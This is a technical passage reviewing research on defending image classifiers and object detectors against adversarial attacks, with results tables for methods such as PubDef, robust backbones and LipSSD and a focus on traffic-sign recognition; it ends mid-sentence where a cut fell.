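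If a transferred attack does more damage than the same attack with full access to the model, the model is probably masking its gradients, and its white-box score probably overstates its robustness. The automated check in *Auto-ART* flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to have this fault.

### Training on other models' adversarial examples

Tramèr and colleagues introduced ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of its adversarial examples from other models. Half the images in each batch are adversarial. For each batch, the source of these images is chosen at random from the model in training and several pretrained models with fixed parameters. The model in training can't weaken attacks that come from the fixed models, so it has to learn to classify those images correctly. The defender can also compute these attacks once, before training starts. The method produces a single classifier,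 not an ensemble.

To test it, they held back three other models, computed five kinds of attack on each and on all three together, and recorded the worst of the 20 results.

| Classifier | Training | Error on clean images (%) | Worst error under transferred attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3 | One-step adversarial | 22.0 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble adversarial, two fixed models | 23.6 | 34.0 |
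| Inception v3 | Ensemble adversarial, three fixed models | 24.2 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | One-step adversarial | 19.8 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble adversarial, two fixed models | 20.2 | 27.0 |

Adding a third fixed model brought little. Most of the benefit came from using attacks that the model in training couldn't influence.

The Inception ResNet v2 model came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 defence competition, averaging 95.3% accuracy on deliberately easy images. But by April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues had added a note to their paper reporting that a newer transfer attack reduced the model's accuracy to 22% at 16/255. They wrote that multi-step adversarial training, which other researchers had by then scaled up to ImageNet, had superseded their method for both white-box and black-box attacks. They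 also cited a 2020 result in which one-step training with a random start and carefully tuned step sizes gave white-box robustness comparable to multi-step training. One-step training can therefore work, but confirming that it has worked requires testing the model with stronger attacks.

### Training against public models

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) returned to the idea with a narrower aim. It assumes an attacker who uses only public models as surrogates and known attack methods, and who can't train a new surrogate or send the target many queries. The defender can download the same public models and train the classifier in advance on attacks generated from them.

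A small trial showed that one model can defend against attacks from several surrogates. The researchers first trained four models, each against attacks from a different surrogate. If the defender picks randomly among these models and the attacker picks randomly among the surrogates, both using the best possible probabilities, the defender gets 73.0% accuracy. A single model trained on all four attacks in equal shares got between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy against each of them.

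The choice of surrogates matters more than their number. Sitawarin and colleagues sort public models by training method: normal, adversarial with an ℓ∞ budget, adversarial with an ℓ2 budget, or designed to withstand corruptions such as blur and noise. Their defence, PubDef, trains on PGD images from one model in each group. For ImageNet they used three groups, because few public ImageNet models have ℓ2 training. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the ℓ2 model lowered accuracy under attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption-trained model lowered it by 31.7. Training on all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by about one point each.

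The test paired 24 public models with 11 attack methods and recorded the worst of the 264 results. These are the scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under the worst transfer attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Standard adversarial training | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | 78.6 | 63.0 |

PubDef lost 1.8 points of clean accuracy, compared with 17.4 for standard adversarial training. Most of the 264 attacks were new to the PubDef model. Its accuracy was 70.6% against the attacks it had trained on and at most 7.6 points lower against unfamiliar ones. PubDef also trains faster, because the defender can prepare the attack images once. The researchers estimate that a 50-epoch run takes as long as 26 epochs of standard adversarial training.

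PubDef is weak against attacks outside its threat model. A white-box PGD attack reduces its accuracy to zero. The Square Attack repeatedly queries the model, changing square patches of the image and using the output scores to guide the search. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries reduced PubDef's accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for standard adversarial training. Adding random noise to every input raised PubDef's accuracy under this attack to 79.8% and that of standard adversarial training to 78.9%, but cut PubDef's accuracy on clean images from 96.1% to 88.9%. An attacker with enough money and data could also train a private surrogate model that the defender has never seen.

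PubDef therefore suits a cloud service that keeps its model secret and watches for query attacks. It is riskier in a product that customers own. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that attackers can extract the weights from a model on a customer's device, which would reduce its accuracy under attack to zero. Standard adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more than PubDef does, but it still gives some protection if the weights leak.

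### How trained classifiers fare in black-box tests

Most research on black-box attacks uses undefended targets. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 such attacks on two ResNet-50 classifiers, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, using 5,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Eleven of the attacks succeeded on more than 40% of images against the ordinary model, and the best on about 90%, but none reached 17% against the adversarially trained one. When they raised the budget to 16/255, only three attacks, all of which query the target, exceeded 20% against standard adversarial training.

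They next ran 14 attacks on nine defended models from RobustBench. The table gives attack success rates for seven of them. LGV is a transfer attack, Square uses queries, and TREMBA combines surrogates with queries. The first three models use standard adversarial training. The other four add heavy data augmentation, pretraining on large datasets, and averaging weights over the training run.

| Target | Parameters (millions) | AutoAttack, white-box (%) | LGV (%) | TREMBA (%) | Square (%) |
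|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 50.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 20.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 43.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 16.1 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 68.9 | 42.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 15.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | 28.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 26.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 8.6 |
| Swin-B | 87.8 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 8.7 |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that larger models resist white-box attacks better, but not black-box attacks. This holds for the four large models, where doubling the size of ConvNeXt or Swin lowered AutoAttack's success rate by one or two percentage points and left the black-box rates almost unchanged. Among the three smaller models, greater size did help against the query-based attack Square, whose success rate fell from 20.6% to 15.1%, but not against LGV. Part of the pattern may be a floor effect, since a success rate of 1% has little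 room to fall.

The training recipe made a larger difference. Square succeeded on 15.1% of images against WideResNet-50-2 and 8.9% against ConvNeXt-B, although the two models are fairly close in size. White-box and black-box robustness generally matched, except in a model that mixes a robust network with an undefended one. Several black-box attacks fooled that model more often than expected from its high leaderboard rank.

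These transfer rates look far better than the 36.2% accuracy that standard adversarial training kept in the PubDef test. Most of the gap is probably due to the surrogates. LGV and the other transfer attacks in the table used undefended surrogates, while half of the 24 models in the PubDef test were robustly trained. Djilani and colleagues found that, against Swin-L, a robust surrogate raised the success rate of the GHOST attack from 0.5% to 8.2%, and adding robust models to the surrogates of the BASES attack raised its success rate from 1.3% to 12.6%. Against an undefended target, robust surrogates lowered success rates by an average of 35 points.

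The reason is that robust models' gradients resemble each other more than they resemble those of ordinary models, even when the robust models' architectures differ. An attacker who suspects adversarial training can download a robust surrogate from RobustBench. A defender's transfer test should therefore include robust surrogates, or it will measure protection only against attackers who use ordinary ones.

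### Ordinary training settings also matter

A model's resistance to black-box attacks also depends on ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Zimmer and Karame varied these settings while training classifiers on clean images only. A lower learning rate made models more resistant to transfer attacks but less resistant to query attacks.

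Their explanation is that the learning rate affects how sharply the loss surface curves around an image. A high learning rate tends to produce a smoother surface. Attacks computed on smooth surrogate models then transfer well, but a query attack needs a larger perturbation to change the label. A low learning rate produces a more sharply curved surface, whose gradients match the surrogate's less closely. Attacks then transfer less well, but a small perturbation can be enough for an attacker who searches with queries.

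The table shows their results for single models on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The transfer attack used ten surrogates at once, and the query attack was Square with 500 queries.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under transfer attack (%) | Accuracy under query attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.1 (the default) | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| Best combination of settings found | 87 | 51 | 30 |
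| Adversarial training | 86 | 69 | 68 |

Adversarial training made the model much more robust to both attacks than the best tuned model, with almost the same clean accuracy. Tuning takes much less compute, but it is a poor substitute. It helped even less on ImageNet, where cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack only from 11% to 20% and lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 47%. All the surrogates used default settings, so the results may not hold against an attacker who trains a surrogate at a low learning rate.

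A team that changes its learning rate or batch size to speed up training may also make the model more robust to one of the two kinds of attack and less robust to the other. A test that uses only one kind could show the improvement and miss the loss.

### Results on traffic signs

Research on sign classifiers relies heavily on two datasets. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 51,839 images of 43 kinds of sign. LISA contains American signs, and researchers often use a subset with about 6,800 images of 16 kinds. Each image has a single label, so both datasets test classifiers rather than detectors.

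Many attack papers also use the same target models, LISA-CNN (0.7 million parameters) and GTSRB-CNN (16.5 million). *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) compared these two and a third specialised network with five general-purpose classifiers. On clean images, all eight had accuracies between 99.3% and 99.9% on LISA and between 96.1% and 99.4% on GTSRB.

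The models differed much more under attack. With full access to each model, Pavlitska and colleagues computed faint, graffiti-like changes to a stop sign to make the model classify it as "speed limit 45". After training on LISA, GTSRB-CNN made this error with 80% confidence and the third specialised network with 89%. ResNet-18, DenseNet and EfficientNet made it too, but with only 31% to 47% confidence. LISA-CNN was the easiest model to attack overall. The comparison covers only two signs per dataset, too few to rank the models precisely, but it shows that the models researchers usually attack are unusually weak.

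The training data also affects how often an attack succeeds. When Pavlitska and colleagues moved a camera towards printed versions of the faint attack, the LISA-CNN architecture gave the attacker's label 100% of the time after training on LISA and 1.7% of the time after training on GTSRB. They suspect that LISA's small size explains the difference.

A defence looks better than it is when the base model starts out weak. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a training method guided by a larger model of images and text. On GTSRB, its gains against shadow attacks were larger for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 because these models began with only 61.4% and 56.7% accuracy under attack. For a defender, the most useful figure is therefore a modern base model's accuracy under attack with the defence in place, rather than the size of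 the improvement.

The same study compared several cheaper defences, giving each its best settings, and many of them did harm:

- Label smoothing, which trains the model to be less certain, cut a vision transformer's accuracy under light attacks on LISA by 37.8 points.
- A Gaussian transformation of the training images cut it by 23.2 points in the same test.
- JPEG compression of the input raised ResNet-18's accuracy under a sticker-like attack on GTSRB by 8.7 points, but methods of this kind consistently reduced accuracy under shadows.
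- Randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input, cost ResNet-18 71.8 points of clean accuracy on LISA.

Teams may consider these changes as alternatives to adversarial training that require less computation. A change that helps against one attack on one dataset may fail badly elsewhere, so teams need to test each one separately on the model that will go into the product.

### Attacks that don't start from a sign

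Adversarial training teaches a model about inputs close to its training images, but an attacker can start from other images. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered company logos and blank coloured discs so that a sign classifier would read them as particular traffic signs. In a vehicle, this would be an appearing attack, because the car would detect a speed limit sign where a person would see a logo.

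The attacks targeted an ordinary classifier for GTSRB signs first, and then one trained with equal weight on clean images and one-step adversarial examples. Training used a very large perturbation budget of ε = 0.3, about 77 steps on the 0–255 scale, and the trained model's accuracy on clean images was 96.4%. All the attacks in the table are digital and white-box, and each counts as a success only if the classifier outputs the exact sign the attacker chose.

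| Starting image | Number of attacks | Success on ordinary classifier (%) | Success on trained classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic signs | 440 | 54.3 | 2.5 |
| Logos | 140 | 85.7 | 11.4 |
| Blank signs with added shapes | 180 | 29.4 | 6.7 |

On the adversarially trained classifier, attacks that began with logos succeeded 4.5 times as often as those that began with real signs. Under simulated changes in brightness, angle and size, they succeeded three times as often. Training still cut the success of the logo attacks by 87%, and almost nine in ten of them failed. Sitawarin and colleagues present these attacks as a new way around adversarial training, but they are better described as exposing a partial gap in it.

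Even these low rates may overstate the model's robustness. One-step adversarial training can mask gradients, so an attack that follows the trained model's own gradients could fail even if the model isn't robust. A transfer attack would help test this, but *DARTS* reports black-box results only for an undefended classifier. In those tests, logo attacks computed on one network fooled another 14.3% of the time, compared with 7.1% for attacks that began with real signs.

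The gap exists because the classifier was trained only on pictures of signs and must assign every image to a sign class. In Sitawarin and colleagues' pipeline, the only safeguard after detection was a confidence threshold, and successful logo attacks on the ordinary classifier had an average confidence of 97.5%. A sensible countermeasure is to add a "not a sign" class, fill it with logos, advertisements and other roadside objects, and run the training attack on those images as well. The test set should include attacks that start from objects that were not in the training data.

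## Adversarially training an object detector

An object detector has up to three losses, for finding each object, drawing a box around it and labeling it, while a classifier has only one. An attacker can target any of the three, so the defender has to decide which loss the training attack should raise. The rest of the training loop is the same as for a classifier. Unless noted otherwise, the mAP scores below count a box as correct if its overlap with the true box, measured as intersection over union (IoU), is at least 0.5.

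### Which loss to attack during training

In many detectors, the loss has three parts:

L = L_cls + L_loc + L_obj

The classification loss L_cls measures how wrong the predicted labels are for candidate boxes that match real objects. The localisation loss L_loc measures the error in those boxes' position and size. The objectness loss L_obj covers every candidate box, including those on empty background, and penalises errors in predicting whether a box contains an object. Some detectors have no separate objectness loss. SSD, an early one-stage detector, treats "background" as one more class, so its classification loss also covers objectness.

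Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, compared the gradients of SSD's two losses. An attack on either loss damaged both labels and boxes, because the two tasks share a backbone. But the gradients differed in size and often in direction. Where one calls for a brighter pixel and the other for a darker one, an attack on the summed loss follows the larger gradient. Zhang and Wang therefore kept the two attacks apart:

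1. Shift the image by a random amount within the budget.
2. Take one full-size step that raises the classification loss.
3. From the same starting point, take one step that raises the localisation loss.
4. Keep whichever of the two images has the higher total loss.
5. Update the detector on that image, with the correct boxes and labels.

SSD was trained in several ways and tested on VOC2007 at ε = 8/255. The table includes DAG, an older attack that makes the detector mislabel objects.

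| Loss that the training attack raises | Clean mAP | Under classification attack | Under localisation attack | Under DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Classification | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 |
| Localisation | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| Sum of the two | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| Worse of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 |

Training on the summed loss, which copies the classifier recipe, gave the lowest clean score and the weakest protection against classification attacks. The detector trained against classification attacks withstood localisation attacks better than the one trained against localisation attacks. Every version lost at least 20 points on clean images.

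Attacking a detector's objectness loss can do far more damage than attacking its classification or localisation loss. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, attacked YOLOv4 on KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, with labels for cars, cyclists and pedestrians. YOLOv4 scored 80.1 mAP on clean images. At ε = 8/255, ten-step attacks on classification and localisation lowered the score by 9.6 and 10.7 points, while an attack on objectness lowered it by 55.8 and filled the images with false detections. SSD has a separate "background" class, which probably explains why a classification attack could ruin its performance but hurt YOLOv4 much less.

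Choi and Tian then trained YOLOv4 against one-step attacks on each loss and tested it with a ten-step objectness attack, both at ε = 4/255. They used KITTI and a subset of COCO with eight traffic-related classes.

| Loss that the training attack raises | mAP on KITTI | mAP on COCO traffic classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Localisation | 37.9 | 33.2 |
| Classification | 39.3 | 31.7 |
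| Objectness | 49.4 | 33.3 |
| Worst of the three | 42.3 | 34.8 |

Training against objectness attacks beat the next-best single loss by ten points on KITTI but made almost no difference on the COCO classes. Choi and Tian suspect that the classification and localisation gradients conflict more on KITTI. They don't report the trained detectors' scores on clean images, so it is unknown whether the training reduced accuracy there. A team training its own detector should compare the options on its own images, with a separate attack on each loss.

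### Starting from a robust backbone

Several early results did not hold under stronger tests. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) noted that earlier studies had tested their defences with PGD steps as large as the whole perturbation budget. They repeated the tests with 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. AARD, a defence that uses an extra component to tell attacked images from clean ones, had originally scored 41.5 mAP under a classification attack. In the new tests it scored 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended SSD. The component recognised only large perturbations, so it missed an attack made in small steps.

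The retest also weakened the case for choosing between losses. Under the classification attack, an SSD trained with Zhang and Wang's method scored 19.6 mAP, while one trained against the ordinary summed loss scored 20.7.

Changing the backbone helped much more. Developers usually take a backbone trained to classify ImageNet photographs, then fine-tune the whole detector on a smaller set of images labelled with bounding boxes. Earlier defences used adversarial examples only during fine-tuning. Li, Chen and Hu started with a ResNet-50 that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They then adversarially trained the whole detector, but cut the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of the usual value so that fine-tuning wouldn't erase its robustness. The table shows their results for Faster R-CNN on VOC2007 at ε = 8/255, where the attacker has full access to each trained detector.

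| Training | Clean mAP | Under classification attack | Under localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Adversarial, robust backbone, full learning rate | 54.2 | 21.2 | 40.4 |
| Adversarial, robust backbone, reduced learning rate | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

The robust backbone raised the clean score and the attacked scores by more than ten points each, but only with the lower learning rate. Using one takes little extra work, since public collections such as RobustBench offer adversarially trained backbones. For the fine-tuning, Li, Chen and Hu used FreeAT, a faster form of adversarial training that reuses the gradients from each model update to refine the perturbation. It gave robustness comparable to that of full PGD training, which took 20 times as long.

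The backbone affected robustness more than the rest of the detector did. On COCO at ε = 4/255, three very different detectors with the same robust ResNet-50 scored between 25.2 and 27.7 mAP under a classification attack. Replacing the ResNet-50 in Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T, a more robust backbone of similar size, raised its mAP from 25.5 to 32.4 under attack and from 49.3 to 55.4 on clean images.

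The Faster R-CNN with the robust ResNet-50 remained weak on small objects. Under attack, it scored 5.6 on small objects and 22.2 on large ones, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, compared with 15.0 and 40.7 on clean images. A road sign covers few pixels until the car is close, so a sign recogniser with a good overall score may still have poor robustness at the distances where early detection matters.

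Li, Chen and Hu also tested whether attacks transfer between their adversarially trained detectors. DN-DETR, a transformer detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, scored 49.1 mAP on clean images and 27.7 when the attack used its own gradients. Attacks computed on the other trained detectors reduced its score to between 33.9 and 35.9. A black-box attacker with an adversarially trained surrogate could therefore lower mAP by about 60% to 70% as much as an attacker with full access to the model.

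### Training on ready-made attack images

Winter and colleagues took a simpler approach in the CEA benchmark by attacking the VOC2007 training images in advance. They then fine-tuned YOLOv3 for 50 epochs and Faster R-CNN for 20 on the attacked images. These images stay the same throughout training, unlike in the loop of Mądry and colleagues, where the attack changes as the model learns. Keeping the images fixed makes it practical to use slow attacks such as OSFD, which takes 44 seconds per image.

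The table gives mAP for YOLOv3. The numbers after CAA and EBAD are their ε settings. The attacker computed the OSFD images on YOLOv3.

| Training images | Clean | CAA 30 | EBAD 10 | EBAD 50 | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.8 | 6.0 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 67.6 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
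| EBAD 10 | 75.4 | 38.1 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 36.9 | 66.2 |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| CAA 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Training on weak attacks gave little protection against strong ones. The detector trained on EBAD at ε = 10 scored 70.1 mAP under that attack but only 39.3 under EBAD at ε = 50. Training on more distorted images didn't fully protect the detector either. EBAD at ε = 50 changes an image far more visibly than OSFD does, yet the detector trained on it scored only 49.4 mAP under OSFD.

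The attacks' aims help explain this. OSFD mainly disrupts where the detector places its boxes, while EBAD changes the labels, and a detector trained on one attack remained weakest at the task that attack had disrupted least. Under OSFD, the detector trained on EBAD 50 lost 17.0 points of AP_loc, the score for finding objects regardless of label, and 13.5 points of CSR, the share of objects found with the right label. Under EBAD 50, the detector trained on OSFD lost 11.1 points of AP_loc and 19.5 of CSR.

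The detector trained on a mix of 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD 50 avoided both weaknesses. It scored within half a point of the OSFD-trained detector on clean images and under OSFD, and 11.3 points higher under EBAD 50. It also scored 69.6 under CAA, which was not in its training mix, compared with 66.3 for the detector trained on CAA. However, CAA was not an entirely new kind of attack, because CAA and EBAD have the same aim and Winter and colleagues computed both with the same two surrogates.

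They also tried replacing some of the attacked images with clean ones:

| Share of attacked images | CAA-trained, clean | CAA-trained, under OSFD | OSFD-trained, clean | OSFD-trained, under OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72.2 | 53.0 | 73.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% | 72.8 | 49.4 | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| 50% | 73.6 | 41.4 | 71.8 | 66.0 |
| 25% | 74.2 | 23.0 | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| 0% | 75.8 | 8.3 | 75.8 | 8.3 |

Winter and colleagues conclude that a fully attacked training set is probably best. The results from training on CAA images support this, since cutting the attacked share to 25% gained only 2 points on clean images and lost two-thirds of the protection against OSFD. With OSFD training images, the same cut lost only 5 of 61 points of protection against OSFD, although the losses were larger against other attacks, including 8.8 points under CAA 30. A team that knows which attack it faces may therefore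 need fewer attacked images than one preparing for unknown attacks. The OSFD-trained detector's clean score falls and then rises as the attacked share shrinks, which suggests that differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

Fine-tuning on clean images alone helped against relabelling attacks. Under EBAD 10, it raised CSR from 42.1 to 60.9 but AP_loc only from 64.7 to 65.6. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to a smaller difference between the training and test photographs, since the original detector was trained on COCO. Fine-tuning may also have helped because it changed the detector's weights, while the attack images still targeted the old ones.

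Faster R-CNN showed the same pattern, but its score on clean images fell further and the training protected it less against unfamiliar attacks. It scored 74.3 on clean images after fine-tuning on the OSFD and EBAD mix, compared with 80.4 after clean fine-tuning. Training on the mix raised its score under OSFD computed on the undefended Faster R-CNN from 3.6 to 65.8. The version trained on CAA scored only 38.0 under that attack.

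### Did the test attack the trained detector?

The meaning of these scores depends on whether Winter and colleagues computed new attacks against each trained detector or reused the images that had fooled the undefended one. They say that they used the same set of attacks as before and never mention recomputing them. The results point strongly to reuse:

- The detector trained on EBAD 50 scored 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 under EBAD 10. An attack computed on that detector should lower its score.
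- OSFD images computed on YOLOv3 used to hurt YOLOv3 much more than those computed on Faster R-CNN, leaving it with 6.6 and 22.4 mAP. After OSFD training, the scores were 69.1 and 69.8. The advantage of full access had almost vanished, as one would expect if the attack had used the old weights.
- At 44 seconds per image, recomputing OSFD on the 4,952 test images would take about 60 hours per detector. For the 24 fine-tuned versions of YOLOv3, that comes to about two months on one graphics card.

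If so, the rise from 6.6 to 68.9 mAP shows that the new detector resists transfer attacks that use images prepared on its undefended predecessor. That is useful because an attacker may well start from a public YOLOv3. The score doesn't measure how well the detector would hold up if the attacker obtained the trained detector itself or trained a surrogate in the same way.

Li, Chen and Hu's results suggest that the difference could be large. Their best Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone still scored 32.2 mAP on the same test images when the attack used the detector's own gradients. The two studies used different training and attacks, so their results aren't directly comparable. To measure the difference, a tester would have to run OSFD again on the trained detector, and on a second detector trained in the same way to serve as a surrogate.

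Winter and colleagues trained only YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, both with convolutional backbones, so the results don't show how DETR or DINO would respond. They also left out adversarial patches, so a detector that passes this test could still miss a stop sign with a sticker on it.

### Limiting how sharply the output can change

Adversarial training prepares a detector for particular attacks. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) instead built a detector whose internal signals can't change sharply when the image changes slightly.

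Their method limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the number L for which

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

holds for every image x and perturbation δ. With L = 1, the network g can't enlarge a perturbation, as measured by the ℓ2 norm. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a chain of layers that each have a constant of at most 1 also has a constant of at most 1.

A convolution's constant equals its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input. Dividing the weights by that value would enforce the limit, but it would also shrink the smaller singular values, and useful signals would fade over many layers. LipSSD pushes all the singular values towards 1 by repeating this update on a rearranged matrix M of the layer's weights:

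M ← (3/2)M − (1/2)M Mᵀ M

A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one update and 0.995 after two. LipSSD also replaces the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with one that sorts values within small groups and so discards nothing.

Lébé and colleagues left the part that predicts box coordinates unconstrained because it is still unclear how well constrained networks can learn to predict coordinates. They also kept one pooling layer that can triple the size of a perturbation. The design therefore gives no mathematical guarantee for the final detections. Training can't start from ordinary pretrained weights and takes about twice as long as for SSD, but the finished detector runs just as fast.

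The constraint lowers accuracy on clean images. On VOC2007, SSD scored 78.7 mAP on clean images and LipSSD scored 56.6. Under a hiding attack with full access and an ℓ2 budget of 3, SSD scored 2.2 and LipSSD scored 37.4. A looser version, SLipSSD, scored 65.1 on clean images and 19.5 under the attack. Developers can adjust the balance between clean accuracy and robustness with a single setting in the classification loss.

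The next table compares the looser version with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 5. The adversarially trained detectors use Zhang and Wang's method, so their training included the classification and localisation attacks but not the other three.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Hiding attack | Appearing attack | Relabelling attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
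| SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 13.6 |
| SSD, adversarially trained | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD, adversarially trained | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 36.2 | 53.7 |

Adversarial training gave far more protection than the looser constraint at almost the same clean score. Combining them gave slightly worse results on the familiar attacks and better results on the new ones, by 15.3 points for relabelling. That makes the constraint more useful as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement. The comparison leaves out the stricter LipSSD, which might have done better against these attacks.

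These budgets are small. Lébé and colleagues measure them on pixel values from 0 to 1, and their VOC2007 images contain 270,000 values. A budget of 5, spread evenly, changes each value by about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale, compared with up to 8 in the tests by Zhang and Wang. An attacker can also change fewer pixels by larger amounts.

### Results on driving data

On KITTI, the constraint reduced clean-image accuracy much less. SSD scored 79.8 mAP on clean images, SLipSSD 80.0 and LipSSD 76.8. Under a hiding attack with a budget of 1, SSD fell to 32.7 while LipSSD scored 75.9. With a budget of 3, SSD scored 1.6 and LipSSD 64.9. The design also worked on FCOS, another one-stage detector, where it lowered the clean-image score by 4.0 points and raised the score under a classification attack with a budget of 1 from 35.1 to 69.0.

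The KITTI images measured 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, so a budget of 1, spread evenly, changes each colour value by only about a seventh of a step. Only a more concentrated perturbation would survive rounding in a saved image file. Every attack in the study had full access to the detector, and Lébé and colleagues report no transfer or query attacks. They also didn't adversarially train a detector on KITTI for comparison.

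Evidence from other driving studies is sparse. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* lists four robust-training defences for object detectors, three for fog or haze and one for lane markings. *AdROD* (2026) applies an ensemble to driving cameras. Evidence on road signs is especially sparse. Neither KITTI's three classes nor VOC2007's 20 include them. Choi and Tian's COCO subset includes stop signs, but they report no separate score for them.

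## Combining several models in an ensemble

An attacker has to fool enough of an ensemble's members at once to change the combined decision. The members can be ordinary models, adversarially trained ones or a mix. Each extra member adds computation for every image, which is a bigger problem in a car than in a data centre.

### Ways to combine the outputs

A classifier ensemble can average its members' scores for each class. Averaging takes account of confidence, which helps on clean images, where wrong predictions often have low confidence. It works less well when an attack makes one member confidently wrong. Suppose that, for an image of a stop sign, two models give "stop" 0.6 and "speed limit" 0.4, and a third, which the attack has fooled, gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The averages are 0.40 and 0.60, so the ensemble reports a speed limit even though two of its three members were right. A majority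 vote ignores confidence and returns "stop", but it has no winner when three members give three different labels.

With detectors, the software first has to work out which boxes refer to the same object, usually by grouping boxes that overlap enough. It can then keep an object if any detector reported it, if most did, or only if all did. The best rule depends on the attack. Suppose one attack hides a real sign from each of three detectors 20% of the time, and another makes each detector report the same false sign 20% of the time. If the detectors fail independently, the attacks succeed at these rates:

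| Rule for keeping an object | Hiding attack succeeds (%) | Appearing attack succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector reports it | 0.8 | 48.8 |
| Most detectors report it | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| All detectors report it | 48.8 | 0.8 |

Keeping every detection protects best against attacks that hide stop signs, but it also keeps every detector's false detections. If each of the three detectors reports a nonexistent object in 5% of clean images, again independently, the ensemble will do so in 14.3% of them.

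### What a majority vote gains

The 10.4% in the table comes from adding two cases. The attack fools exactly two of the three models with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8, or 9.6%, and all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. For a success rate p against each model, the majority fails with probability:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

This formula assumes that the models fail independently. If the same images fool all three, the majority fails 20% of the time, as often as one model. If the models behave identically on half the images and independently on the other half, the majority fails 15.2% of the time.

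A majority vote can also fail more often than its members do. Suppose that, out of 100 attacked images, 10 fool only models A and B, 10 fool only B and C, and 10 fool only A and C. Each model fails on 20 images, but the majority fails on 30. Voting also increases failures when the models fail independently and the attack fools each one more than half the time. If three such models each fail 70% of the time, the majority fails 78.4% of the time. Transfer attacks often reach such rates against ordinary models, so a vote among ordinary models may give no protection against a strong attack. To find out, a tester needs to record which members each image fools, because the members' separate failure rates don't show how much their failures overlap.

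### Making the members fail on different images

The simplest way to reduce the overlap is to choose members with different architectures and training data. For detectors, this mainly means different backbones, since attacks transfer readily between detectors that share one. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) supports this approach by proving that, for linear models, the success of a transferred attack depends directly on how similar the two models are. In its experiments, among models that performed almost equally well on clean data, the one that did best on attacked data differed more from the original model as the attack grew stronger.

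Developers can also train the members to differ. Many of these methods use the gradient similarity between two models, which Zimmer and Karame define as:

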